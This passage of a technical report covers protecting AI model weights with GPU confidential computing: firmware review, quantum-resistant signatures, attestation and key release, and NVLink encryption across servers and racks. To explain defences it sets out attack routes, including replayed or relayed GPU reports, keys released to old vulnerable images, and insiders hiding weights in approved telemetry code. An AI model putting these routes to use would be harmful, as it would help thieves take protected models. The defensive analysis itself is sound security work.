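The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, runs a firmware review programme called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). A vendor hires an approved security firm to examine its firmware, and the firm publishes a short report with a hash of the version it examined. Customers can compare that hash with the measurement in an attestation report to check whether their device runs the reviewed code. The vendor does not have to publish its source code.

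NCC Group (2023) examined Caliptra for Microsoft in August and September 2023, before its first release, and reported findings in the boot ROM, among other parts. The timing was useful because a chip maker can't correct a boot ROM after manufacture. Independent firms have also used formal verification, which proves mathematically that a circuit has certain properties, on Caliptra's hardware.

Component suppliers now use S.A.F.E. approval in their marketing. PUFsecurity (2026) promoted an approved root-of-trust component at Microsoft's Caliptra workshop in October 2026. But approval of one component reveals little about the rest of the accelerator's firmware.

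A review also goes out of date quickly, because NVIDIA usually ships the GPU System Processor's firmware with its drivers, and each driver update may bring code that no outside reviewer has read. Customers of closed firmware must also trust a reviewer whom the vendor chose and paid. Such a review is still better than none, because the reviewer can read source code that independent researchers cannot.

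Researchers without the source code have trouble locating the root of trust, just as they could not settle which processor signs attestation reports. Linux kernel developers place it in the FSP, while Gu and colleagues trace the device's identity certificate to a different boot ROM, in the GPU System Processor. Gu and colleagues think NVIDIA may have moved functions between processors over time. An auditor would need to know the current arrangement to decide which firmware to examine first.

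### Quantum computers and fixed signature schemes

Another weakness of boot ROMs is that they can outlast the cryptography they contain. Leaving aside some formatting, NVIDIA signs firmware whose hash is *h* by computing *s = h^d mod n*, where *d* is secret. The GPU then uses the public numbers *e* and *n* to check that *s^e mod n = h*. A forger could find *d* by factoring *n* into its two primes. No published method can do this for a 3,072-bit *n* on an ordinary computer, but a large enough quantum computer could do it with Shor's algorithm. The same algorithm would break the elliptic-curve keys that identify each H100.

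Encrypted weights are at risk even before a capable quantum computer exists, because an attacker can record them now and decrypt them later, whereas forged signatures become a danger only once there is such a computer. A hostile host can save the H100's key exchange with the driver, along with the encrypted weights that pass through the bounce buffer. If the exchange relies on ordinary Diffie–Hellman, a future quantum computer could recover the session keys. How much this matters depends on whether anyone will still want today's weights by then.

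Replacing a signature scheme is fairly easy in software. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, defines crypto agility as the ability to replace algorithms in software, hardware and firmware without disrupting operations. A boot ROM has almost none of this agility. NVIDIA could add quantum-resistant checks to later firmware, but an attacker who could forge the first RSA signature could replace that firmware, along with the new checks. A new identity key has the same problem if the old one has to certify it. Unless NVIDIA built an undocumented second scheme into the ROM, Hopper and Blackwell owners would have to replace the chips to fix this.

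The size of quantum-resistant signatures is another obstacle. A signature from ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of NIST's main quantum-resistant signature standard, takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 384 bytes for 3,072-bit RSA. Designers therefore have to allow for larger keys, signatures and memory buffers before they finalize the chip design.

US rules for national security systems make quantum-safe firmware signatures the default by 2025 and the only option by 2030, according to PQShield's *Post-Quantum Secure Boot for Processors and FPGAs*. Commercial AI laboratories generally do not fall under these rules, but their chip suppliers also sell to the government. The host is further behind in some respects. According to the UEFI Forum, which maintains the standard for boot firmware, host secure boot widely uses 2,048-bit RSA.

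Caliptra has supported LMS, an optional quantum-resistant signature scheme, since version 1.0. The security of LMS depends only on the strength of a hash function. The signer must never use the same one-time key twice, which is manageable for firmware because vendors sign new releases fairly rarely. Version 2 adds ML-DSA-87 and puts two signatures on each identity certificate, one from ML-DSA-87 and one from an elliptic-curve scheme. If the verifier checks both signatures, a forger has to break both schemes.

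### The announcements of late 2026

ML-DSA's security depends on the difficulty of problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems in quasi-polynomial time, which is much faster than previously known methods for large enough problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that this does not break ML-DSA or ML-KEM, the related key-exchange standard, because at the sizes these standards use, the new attack needs far more computation than older attacks that were already impractical.

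*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) reaches the same conclusion, and NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards. But the Cryptography Incident Review Group expects the attack to improve and does not know whether improvements will threaten schemes in practical use. It recommends continuing the move to quantum-resistant cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older schemes with far fewer resources.

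The group also advises developers to choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations and make each scheme easy to replace. Caliptra 2 follows the first recommendation by using ML-DSA-87. It follows the second only in part, by pairing ML-DSA with an elliptic-curve signature. The pairing would help if someone broke ML-DSA with an ordinary computer, but a quantum computer able to break ML-DSA would almost certainly break the elliptic-curve signature too. Pairing ML-DSA with a hash-based scheme such as LMS would be safer. Caliptra is weakest on the third recommendation, because a chip maker cannot change its boot ROM or cryptographic circuits after manufacture.

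On 2 December, US agencies issued a separate warning that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said these discoveries were separate from the lattice results.

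The discoveries remain unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether they affect the RSA or elliptic-curve schemes in current GPUs. A laboratory buying accelerators now can still ask the vendor which schemes the boot ROM accepts and whether the GPU can switch to another scheme without a new chip.

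## What remote attestation proves

Firmware measurements protect a system only if someone compares them with known good values and acts on the result. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document, divides this work among three roles. The attester is the machine being checked, and it produces signed evidence about itself. The verifier compares that evidence with reference values, which are measurements already judged acceptable, and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to make a decision.

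When a laboratory runs an encrypted model on a rented server, the server is the attester and the key server is the relying party. The verifier can be a separate service or part of the key server. NVIDIA certifies each GPU's identity key and publishes reference values for the GPU's firmware.

The server can send its evidence to the key server, which forwards it to the verifier. Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model. In their passport model, the server first gets a signed result from the verifier and then shows it to one or more relying parties, such as the key server. This saves work when a server needs several keys, but the server's state may change after the verifier signs the result.

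Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the machine, from trust, a choice made by the relying party. A valid report shows that a device with a particular key signed a set of measurements after a specific challenge. The laboratory still has to decide whether the measured code should have the weights.

### Checking one GPU

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the individual results that its verifiers record. A complete check runs roughly as follows:

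1. The verifier sends the server a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
2. The GPU signs a report that contains the nonce and its measurements.
3. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
4. It follows the GPU's certificates back to NVIDIA, and checks that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report.
5. It asks NVIDIA's revocation service whether NVIDIA has withdrawn any of the certificates. This query has its own nonce, so an attacker cannot replay an old favourable answer.
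6. It fetches two signed lists of reference values, called reference integrity manifests. One covers the driver and the other covers the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. It checks their signatures and certificates too.
7. It compares the measurements with the manifests, and records whether secure boot is on and debugging is off.
8. It issues an overall pass or fail, along with the individual results.

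The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements may be older. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may record values at start-up and sign them much later. If an attacker uses a bug to take over a running program, the start-up measurements stay the same, so a new report would look just like one from before the break-in.

A pass also doesn't mean the firmware is up to date. The verifier checks that each manifest has the same version number as the GPU's software, so it compares an old driver with the old driver's own manifest. IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* shows an entry for driver 535.104.05, which belongs to the same series as the early-access release for the H100. Unless NVIDIA revokes the manifest's certificate, a GPU with such a driver can pass. The result includes the version numbers, but the laboratory has to write its own rule to reject anything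 below a minimum version.

### NVIDIA's verifiers

NVIDIA offers three ways to run these checks:

| Verifier | Where the comparison happens | What the customer has to trust, besides the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) | NVIDIA's cloud | NVIDIA's service, its token-signing key, its manifests and its revocation answers |
| Local verifier | The customer's machine | That machine, plus NVIDIA's manifests and revocation answers |
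| Trust Outpost | The customer's site | The site's stored copies of NVIDIA's manifests and revocation answers, and whoever maintains them |

NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) issues a signed token that other software can check without having to parse GPU reports. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service, NRAS runs in an attested trusted execution environment (TEE). NVIDIA also collects each GPU's unique identity and the customer's IP address, so it can learn a good deal about where a laboratory uses confidential computing.

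NVIDIA recommends NRAS for most production systems in its *Deployment Guide*, and labels it "most secure" in the title of *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. That label is reasonable for a customer who might misconfigure their own verifier. But for a laboratory worried about an intruder in NVIDIA's cloud, NRAS adds another service that an attacker could use to issue false verdicts.

The local verifier avoids that risk, but it still needs NVIDIA's manifest and revocation services, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*. If the verifier runs inside the virtual machine requesting the key, the key server can't rely on its result until the CPU's report shows that the verifier is unaltered.

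### Releasing the key

Suppose a laboratory encrypts weights *W* with a data key *D*, and then encrypts *D* with another key, *K*, which never leaves its key server. It can store both ciphertexts, *E_D(W)* and *E_K(D)*, in an ordinary cloud account. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a reference design for getting *D* into a TEE, and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a similar procedure that includes the GPU. Together they work like this:

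1. The host starts the laboratory's approved image in a confidential virtual machine and assigns it a GPU.
2. The virtual machine opens an encrypted connection to the key server and receives a nonce.
3. It creates a temporary key pair, with a public key *p* and a secret key *s* that stays in its private memory.
4. It collects a CPU report that contains the nonce, *p* and the measurements of its software, and a GPU report that contains the same nonce.
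5. It sends both reports and *E_K(D)* to the key server.
6. If the reports satisfy the laboratory's policy, the key server recovers *D* and returns *E_p(D)*.
7. The virtual machine uses *s* to recover *D*, decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPU.

The host carries all these messages but never has *s*, so it cannot recover *D*. Each check stops a different way around this:

| Check | What can happen without it |
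|---|---|
| Fresh nonce | The host replays a report from before it altered the machine |
| Signature and certificate chain | Ordinary software makes up a report |
| Revocation | A device passes even though NVIDIA knows that someone has its key |
| CPU and GPU firmware versions | The host loads old firmware with a known flaw |
| Measurement of the guest image | Any program in a confidential virtual machine can get the key |
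| Debug state | The host inspects the program while it holds the weights |
| GPU report | The virtual machine sends the weights to an unprotected GPU |
| Temporary key inside the report | The host substitutes its own public key and decrypts *D* |
| Requester's identity | Someone else runs the approved image on their own hardware and gets the key |

A key server that skips one of these checks still works for legitimate requests, so its owner may not notice. For that reason, NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* calls for positive and negative tests after any update to the verifier or key server. A negative test would present an old report or an unapproved image and confirm that the key server refuses it.

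Anyone who can edit the key service's policy can avoid the attestation checks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the administrator's account at a cloud provider. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, changes the policy to allow their own requests, and decrypts the weights without attacking a TEE. The provider could also bypass the policy, because it runs the key service.

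A laboratory can avoid this by running a key server on its own machines. It then has to secure a connection over an outside network and write software that validates attestation reports correctly, which is difficult. It could also run the key server inside the TEE, so the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this, but some current TEEs lack persistent storage for the key. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

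### Two genuine reports from different machines

The key server needs both the CPU's report, which describes the virtual machine, and the GPU's report, which describes the GPU's firmware and settings. Intel (2026) offers GPU-only attestation but warns that it is not a complete solution. An attacker with an ordinary server could forward the nonce to a genuine H100 elsewhere and return its valid report. If the key server checked only the GPU's report, it would send the key to memory that the attacker can read.

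Current tools join the CPU and GPU attestation reports in several ways. Intel's service verifies the CPU's report, sends the GPU's report to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), and includes the result in a token signed by Intel. NVIDIA binds the CPU, GPU and guest evidence to one nonce. The security vendor Fortanix validates both reports and issues a single certificate covering them.

A shared nonce shows that both devices answered the same challenge, but not that they are in the same server. A malicious host could give the virtual machine a fake GPU and relay the attestation request to a real GPU in another building. Birkholz and colleagues require systems to tie evidence securely to the environment it describes, so that a verifier cannot accept claims from a different environment. They leave the method to the designers.

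On the H100, the link between the CPU's and GPU's attestation reports depends mainly on software in the virtual machine. By checking that the CPU's report shows an approved image, the key server verifies that approved software collected the GPU's report. The driver in that image sends data only through an authenticated session with the GPU, and a fake GPU cannot establish that session. If the host relays the whole session to a genuine GPU elsewhere, the weights end up on that GPU, and the host still sees only ciphertext.

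This defence fails if the virtual machine accepts a report from one GPU and sends the weights to another. The virtual machine's software should therefore check that the identity in the report matches the GPU at the other end of the session. The key server cannot confirm the match from two separate reports, so it has to rely on the approved image for this check.

An attacker could also take the encrypted weights and run the approved image on a complete, genuine server in their own laboratory, where they have time to attack the hardware. The attestation measurements would all still be correct. An attacker who had extracted a device's attestation key could sign a false report without running the image.

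The owner can make this harder by releasing keys only to particular devices. NVIDIA's results include each GPU's unique identifier, which the key server can compare with a list of machines in trusted data centres. Birkholz and colleagues make a similar case for trusting specific devices instead of everything a manufacturer makes, because physical possession allows further attacks. The list has to cover CPUs as well as GPUs, and someone has to update it whenever a technician replaces a part. The list also doesn't show where a device is now.

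### Revocation, outages and large fleets

Revocation is especially important for GPUs because their certificates may never expire in practice. In Intel's sample result, the GPU's certificate lasts until 31 December 9999, while the certificates for its manifests expire in 2027. If a device's key leaks, a verifier that accepts any genuine NVIDIA GPU will keep accepting the device until NVIDIA revokes its certificate.

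NVIDIA's *API Documentation* gives an example command for checking revocation that turns off both the nonce and the verification of the response. This is harmless in a demonstration, but a verifier that used the same command could accept a forged or outdated response from the host, which would defeat revocation.

NVIDIA's *Releases* records that, until December 2024, the company's attestation service, NRAS, could pass a driver whose manifest certificate was on hold, a status NVIDIA uses for pre-release drivers. Customers must now ask for such drivers explicitly. Under the old rule, a customer who checked only the overall verdict could have released a key to pre-release software, though the rule did not let an attacker forge a report.

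If the laboratory finds a flaw in an old serving image, it must also revoke its own approval by removing that image from the key server's policy. Otherwise an attacker can start the old image, pass attestation, and exploit the flaw to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". NVIDIA advises customers to preserve rollback values when they update an image, so they can return to the previous version if the new one fails. The laboratory should keep those values outside the active policy, because otherwise the old image would stay approved and an attacker could use it in this way.

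If NRAS is slow or unavailable, Intel's service returns an error instead of a combined token, and a long delay can make the nonce expire. Servers that already hold the weights can usually keep working, since they don't need the key again, but new and restarted servers cannot load the model. A laboratory could let them skip attestation during an outage, but an attacker could then cause an outage to get the key.

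Local checking reduces this dependence. Intel's optional local verifier reaches a verdict without calling NRAS, though it still needs reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA. Trust Outpost stores both on site, and NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes it as suitable for large deployments and networks without an outside connection. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it, and they have to decide how long to trust stored revocation data, because a site that updates it weekly may accept a revoked GPU for up to a week.

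A large fleet needs many checks at once, particularly after a power failure. Intel accepts up to eight GPUs per request, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need at least 12,500 requests. NVIDIA says NRAS can handle data centres with thousands of GPUs without slowing down, but it gives no measurements. It also warned in an advisory notice that it would rate-limit requests without an NVIDIA API key after 15 August 2025.

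Verifiers can reduce this work by reusing results for a short time. They can also replace individual nonces with an epoch identifier, a value that a central service sends to every machine and changes periodically. The verifier then need not store a separate nonce for each GPU. But an attacker can replay a report until the epoch ends, so shorter epochs are safer.

### Approved code that leaks the weights

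Attestation is least useful against an insider who gets malicious code approved. Suppose an engineer changes the part of the serving software that records performance statistics. The change looks like a routine improvement, but it also hides a few bytes of the weights in each record. A reviewer misses this, the laboratory builds the new image, and an administrator adds its measurement to the attestation policy.

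A program can pass every check in the key-release procedure and still slowly send out the weights, because the hash in the attestation report identifies the program but gives no information about what it will do.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want everyone with something at stake to be able to audit the source code. They also recommend reproducible builds, in which two parties build the same source separately and get identical files. Comparing the files exposes a compromised build machine that adds its own code. Reproducible builds require the compiler, the container builder and the tool that packages the final image to produce the same output every time. But two builds of the engineer's malicious source would also match, so catching it still requires someone to read the source carefully.

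Requiring more approvers makes it harder for an engineer to get a disguised leak through code review. If each reviewer independently missed such a leak one time in five, two would both miss it one time in 25. In practice the benefit is smaller, because a disguise that fools one reviewer may well fool another. Changes to the key-release policy should also need more than one approver, or the engineer could skip code review by persuading one administrator. In the container version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the platform operator helps register the reference values, even though the design is supposed to protect the model from that operator. The laboratory should therefore require its own approval before any new value takes effect.

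A public log permanently records each approved version of the software. Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI tools for WhatsApp, combines attestation with such a log, according to the design catalogue sysdesign-wiki. If the key server releases keys only to images in the log, an insider cannot secretly approve a special version and later erase the evidence. The log may deter insiders and help investigators, but it cannot recover stolen weights. A laboratory that keeps its code secret could publish only hashes, which would show outsiders that the code had changed but not how.

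The most direct way to help reviewers is to give them less code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a small, generic program that loads and runs different models, so that a new model does not require new code. They also advise starting from an empty container image and removing every unnecessary library. A serving program still needs an operating system kernel and large components such as the machine-learning library PyTorch. Reviewers can examine the laboratory's own changes closely, but they will have to take much of the rest on trust.

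The laboratory can also limit where the program sends data. In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the enclave communicates only through a fixed channel to the host. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* disables remote login and the root shell. These restrictions remove easy ways to steal weights, but the program must still send answers to users and could hide weights in them. RAND's proposed limits on output rates would slow such a leak even if reviewers missed the code responsible.

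Attestation is harder to use for training than for serving because researchers may change training code several times a day, while serving software can stay the same for weeks. NVIDIA's procedure calls for new measurements and an approved policy change each time measured code changes. A laboratory with 200 researchers who each made three changes a day would have to approve 600 new versions daily. Reviewers would either delay the research or start approving changes without reading them properly.

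To let researchers change their experiments without a new approval each time, a lab can measure and approve only a stable outer program, which holds the decryption key and runs the researchers' code in a restricted area. The outer program could also encrypt every checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights during training) before it leaves the TEE. But the researchers' code often needs to read the weights or the gradients used to update them, and it has to return results. The more data it can return, the more easily an insider can hide weights in it.

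Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not cover the design of confidential training in their paper, but they suggest that models at SL4 or SL5 may need it so that even the laboratory's own staff never have direct access to the weights. Their alternative is to train on tightly secured ordinary servers, encrypt the finished model for serving, and destroy the unencrypted copy. This avoids approving every experiment through attestation, but it leaves the weights exposed to anyone who breaks into those servers during training.

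## Extending protection from one GPU to a rack and a cluster

The first production release of confidential mode protected one GPU per virtual machine, and one GPU has too little memory for a frontier model. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Rubin, NVIDIA's newest GPU, has 288 gigabytes according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, so the weights alone would need four of them.

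Training needs much more memory. In a common set-up, each weight takes 16 bytes: two for the working copy, two for its gradient (which tells the training software how to adjust the weight), and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages. A trillion weights then need 16 terabytes, which takes 56 Rubin GPUs to hold, not counting intermediate results. Developers use thousands more GPUs to finish training in a reasonable time.

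### What the GPUs send each other

Engineers usually combine several ways of splitting a model, and each puts different data on the links:

| How the work is split | What the GPUs exchange | Usual link |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer's matrices are cut into pieces | Partial results, several times per layer | NVLink |
| Different GPUs hold different layers | The output of each group of layers | NVLink or the data-centre network |
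| Different GPUs hold different "experts", parts of the model that handle only some tokens | Intermediate results for each token | NVLink, sometimes the network |
| Each group of GPUs trains a full copy on different data | Gradients | The network |
| GPUs store the weights in pieces and gather them just before use | Weights and gradients | NVLink and the network |

PCIe carries the weights when a server loads the model, and later carries prompts, answers and commands. Data going to other servers also crosses PCIe to reach the network card.

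Gradients can be as sensitive as the weights. In the simplest form of training, each step computes *θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηgₜ*, where *θₜ* are the weights at step *t*, *gₜ* is the gradient and *η* is the step size. An eavesdropper who knew the starting weights and recorded every gradient could repeat the updates to reconstruct the finished model. Intermediate results reveal less about the weights, but they can expose users' data.

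The protected area can cover a server, a rack or a whole cluster. A typical server has eight GPUs under one operating system. A rack such as NVIDIA's NVL72 connects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs by NVLink, but spreads them over 18 trays, each with its own operating system. Racks connect to each other over InfiniBand or Ethernet, as NVIDIA describes for its Vera Rubin platform.

### Hopper protects PCIe but not NVLink

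NVIDIA originally planned to encrypt traffic between Hopper GPUs. Its slides in *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood* show each GPU reserving some unprotected memory for encrypted bounce buffers, which it would use to exchange data with other GPUs over NVLink. Every exchange would have required extra copying and encryption, and NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption to improve performance.

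The resulting multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, became generally available in 2025 with CUDA 12.8 and driver r570. It assigns eight H100 or H200 GPUs and the four NVLink switches between them to one confidential virtual machine. Traffic between the CPU and GPUs still passes through encrypted bounce buffers, while traffic between GPUs is in plaintext. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, because a hostile switch could copy everything that crosses it.

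A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attacker could read the NVLink traffic. It adds that NVLink is proprietary, so an analyser for it may be hard to obtain. That would discourage a thief with a modest budget, but a state agency could plausibly build an analyser or steal one.

The mode also has practical limits, which NVIDIA (2025) lists in its release notes for driver 580:

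- It works only on air-cooled servers with exactly this arrangement of eight GPUs and four switches.
- GPUs can communicate only through NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, and separate programs cannot share GPU memory.
- NVIDIA's profiling tools do not work.
- The software cannot replace its encryption keys while the virtual machine runs. If a key's supply of counter values runs out, the application crashes.

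Users must shut down the virtual machine and start another to get new keys, so a lab training for months on Hopper would have to plan restarts.

### Blackwell encrypts NVLink

Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at nearly full link speed, according to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum. The software to use them arrived after the chips. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode with encrypted NVLink and up to eight GPUs per virtual machine. But according to NVIDIA's release notes from the same month, each virtual machine could temporarily use only one Blackwell GPU.

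Driver 590 lifted that restriction. A customer in the forum thread reported that eight-GPU B200 servers worked with full NVLink encryption on that driver. BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* reports that Corvex, a cloud company, put such a system into production on 3 March 2026.

NVIDIA now supports the arrangement in its standard software for running confidential containers (packaged applications) on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing servers. Version 1.0.0 covers eight-GPU B200 servers and version 1.1.0 adds the newer B300, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. Every GPU in the server must be in confidential mode, and a multi-GPU virtual machine must take all of them, so a cloud provider cannot split an eight-GPU server between two customers who want four GPUs each.

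One server is enough to run many large models. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a test of the 397-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 on a B300 server. At one byte per weight, that model needs about 400 gigabytes, well within the memory of eight B300 GPUs. A developer running a model this size can keep the weights encrypted on every link inside the server.

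### Direct access to the virtual machine's memory

Both generations still depend on bounce buffers between the CPU and GPU. TEE-I/O, the general name for extending a TEE to devices, removes that detour. It relies on two PCIe standards. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts and authenticates packets on the PCIe link. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a virtual machine comes to trust a device and give it access to private memory:

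1. The CPU's security firmware authenticates the GPU and agrees encryption keys with it.
2. The host configures the GPU's connection and then locks the settings.
3. The virtual machine checks a report of the GPU's identity, firmware and locked settings.
4. If the virtual machine accepts the report, the CPU lets the GPU read and write the machine's private memory.
5. If anyone changes the locked settings afterwards, the connection enters an error state and the GPU loses access.

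The GPU can then fetch weights directly while hardware encrypts them on the link. Any PCIe switch between the two processors must be able to pass the encrypted packets through, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur.

Direct access makes the GPU's firmware even more important, because a compromised GPU could read the virtual machine's private memory, whereas with bounce buffers it can read only the pages that the virtual machine shares with it. Private memory may hold keys and other data that the virtual machine never meant to send to the GPU.

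NVIDIA describes Blackwell as the first GPU capable of TEE-I/O, but the host must support it too. Each CPU designer has its own version:

| Designer | Host technology | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | TDX Connect | Xeon 6 generation |
| AMD | SEV-TIO | EPYC 9005 generation |
| Arm | Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), with an extension for assigning devices | Depends on the companies that build Arm-based chips |

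Operating systems have lagged behind the processors. Linux gained PCIe encryption in February 2026, and it initially worked with AMD's version. Besides link encryption, protection requires the hypervisor to lock the device, pass its report to the virtual machine and set up access to private memory.

Even for ordinary confidential virtual machines, support in standard Linux is recent. In August 2025, NVIDIA's software for Intel hosts needed a special Linux kernel. NVIDIA's container software runs on the standard Ubuntu 25.10 kernel with both AMD and Intel processors, but it still needs patches to QEMU, the program that runs the virtual machines.

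NVIDIA's released software probably did not use direct access in the first half of 2026. Driver 590 still relied on bounce buffers. Version 1.0.0 of the container software supports AMD's Milan and Genoa processors, which predate SEV-TIO. Its Ubuntu 25.10 host also predates Linux's support for PCIe encryption. Intel systems may get direct access first, because the container software also supports Granite Rapids, which belongs to the Xeon 6 generation.

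### Racks with Grace CPUs

The GB200 NVL72 and its successor, the GB300 NVL72, combine Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace CPUs. Many laboratories use these racks, so it matters whether the racks can protect both the GPUs and the CPUs.

Some statements suggest that they can. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a customer asked whether all Grace–Blackwell chips lacked confidential computing or only the small GB10. The reply was that the limitation was specific to the GB10. Supermicro's marketing page *Secure AI* advertises confidential computing on the GB300 NVL72.

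The technical evidence suggests otherwise. NVIDIA's GPUs rely on TDX or SEV for confidential computing, and Grace has neither. Its Arm Neoverse V2 cores also lack the extension that Arm's own confidential virtual machines need. NVIDIA's container release notes list no Grace system. VentureBeat describes the later Vera Rubin rack as the first to offer confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink, which would be wrong if Grace racks already offered this.

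The favourable statements may refer only to the Blackwell GPU's own features. Those features would not protect weights from a hostile operator, who could read the weights in the Grace CPU's memory before they reached the GPU. A laboratory should therefore treat a GB200 or GB300 rack as lacking a full CPU-and-GPU TEE unless NVIDIA documents one and supplies an attestation procedure for it.

### Vera Rubin

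Vera Rubin replaces Grace with Vera, an Arm-compatible CPU with support for confidential computing, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. NVIDIA announced at the CES trade show in January 2026 that the NVL72 version would encrypt every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA calls the rack a single security domain that protects GPU execution, memory and register states.

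This would be a large improvement for serving. The 72 GPUs together have about 20.7 terabytes of memory, so a rack could hold a model with several trillion weights without sending the weights over the data-centre network. Encryption also matters more at this scale because NVLink runs between trays, where an intruder could reach it more easily than the wiring on a single circuit board.

The hardware is shipping. CoreWeave, a cloud company, made Vera Rubin NVL72 available by 1 October 2026 (Patrizio, 2026, *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*), and Amazon followed on 1 December (Buck, 2026, *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*). According to a report from an NVIDIA conference, NVIDIA ships more than 1,000 racks a month, or at least 72,000 GPUs (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*).

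It is less clear whether customers can already turn on the rack-wide confidential mode. NVIDIA says that confidential computing supports Rubin, but its container release notes list nothing beyond the eight-GPU B300 in version 1.1.0. In May, NVIDIA (2026) named eleven cloud providers adopting its confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave, but warned in the same announcement that many of the features described would be offered on a "when-and-if-available basis". Blackwell customers had the chips well before they could use encrypted NVLink, so shipments of Vera Rubin are weak evidence that its software is ready.

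| System | Largest protected group | Traffic between GPUs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | 1 GPU | None | General release in February 2024 |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 GPUs | Plaintext | General release in 2025 |
| Blackwell B200 | 8 GPUs | Encrypted | One GPU in August 2025, eight with driver 590 |
| Blackwell B300 | 8 GPUs | Encrypted | Supported in 2026 |
| GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | No documented CPU-and-GPU TEE | Blackwell has the encryption hardware | Hardware on sale |
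| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs, as announced | Encrypted, as announced | Hardware shipping since autumn 2026; rack-wide software unconfirmed |

NVIDIA has also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier laboratories run models on dedicated servers they rent in other companies' data centres. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) dates the launch to 21 October 2026. The laboratory operates and verifies the machine itself, while the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. The laboratory does not have to defend a virtual machine against its own host, but it does have to trust and maintain the host's operating system.

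### Traffic between racks

Large training runs need more than one 72-GPU rack. Suppose 139 racks, with about 10,000 GPUs, train a model of a trillion weights, and each rack holds a full copy. At two bytes per gradient, each GPU is responsible for about 28 gigabytes of gradients. With a standard method of averaging them across racks, each GPU sends about twice that, or 55 gigabytes, at each step.

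On an ordinary cluster, the network card reads this data straight from the GPU's memory and writes it into a GPU elsewhere, so the CPU doesn't have to copy it. This is called remote direct memory access (RDMA), and NVIDIA's version is GPUDirect RDMA. NVIDIA's driver 580 notes list GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential computing, which makes sense because the GPU's firewall exists to stop other devices from reading protected memory over PCIe.

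Without direct access, the data has to take a longer route:

1. The sending GPU encrypts the data and puts it in a bounce buffer.
2. Its virtual machine decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the network.
3. The receiving virtual machine decrypts the data and encrypts it for its own GPU.
4. The receiving GPU decrypts it.

The operator sees only ciphertext at every stage, so released software can protect a cluster this way, but the CPUs must process every gradient. In the example above, a four-GPU tray would send 220 gigabytes per step by this route and receive the same amount.

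Encryption in the network card is faster but does not protect against the same attackers. NVIDIA's May announcement says its BlueField-4 card, with DOCA software, can encrypt traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second without burdening the host's CPU. If the card receives plaintext from the server, whoever controls the card can read it. Cloud providers often run these cards to isolate customers from one another, so a laboratory would have to trust the operator that confidential computing is meant to exclude.

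MACsec, a common way to encrypt Ethernet traffic, protects one cable at a time, so each switch decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again. IPsec can keep traffic encrypted all the way between two servers. InfiniBand labels packets with partition keys to separate tenants, but despite their name, these keys do not encrypt the packets.

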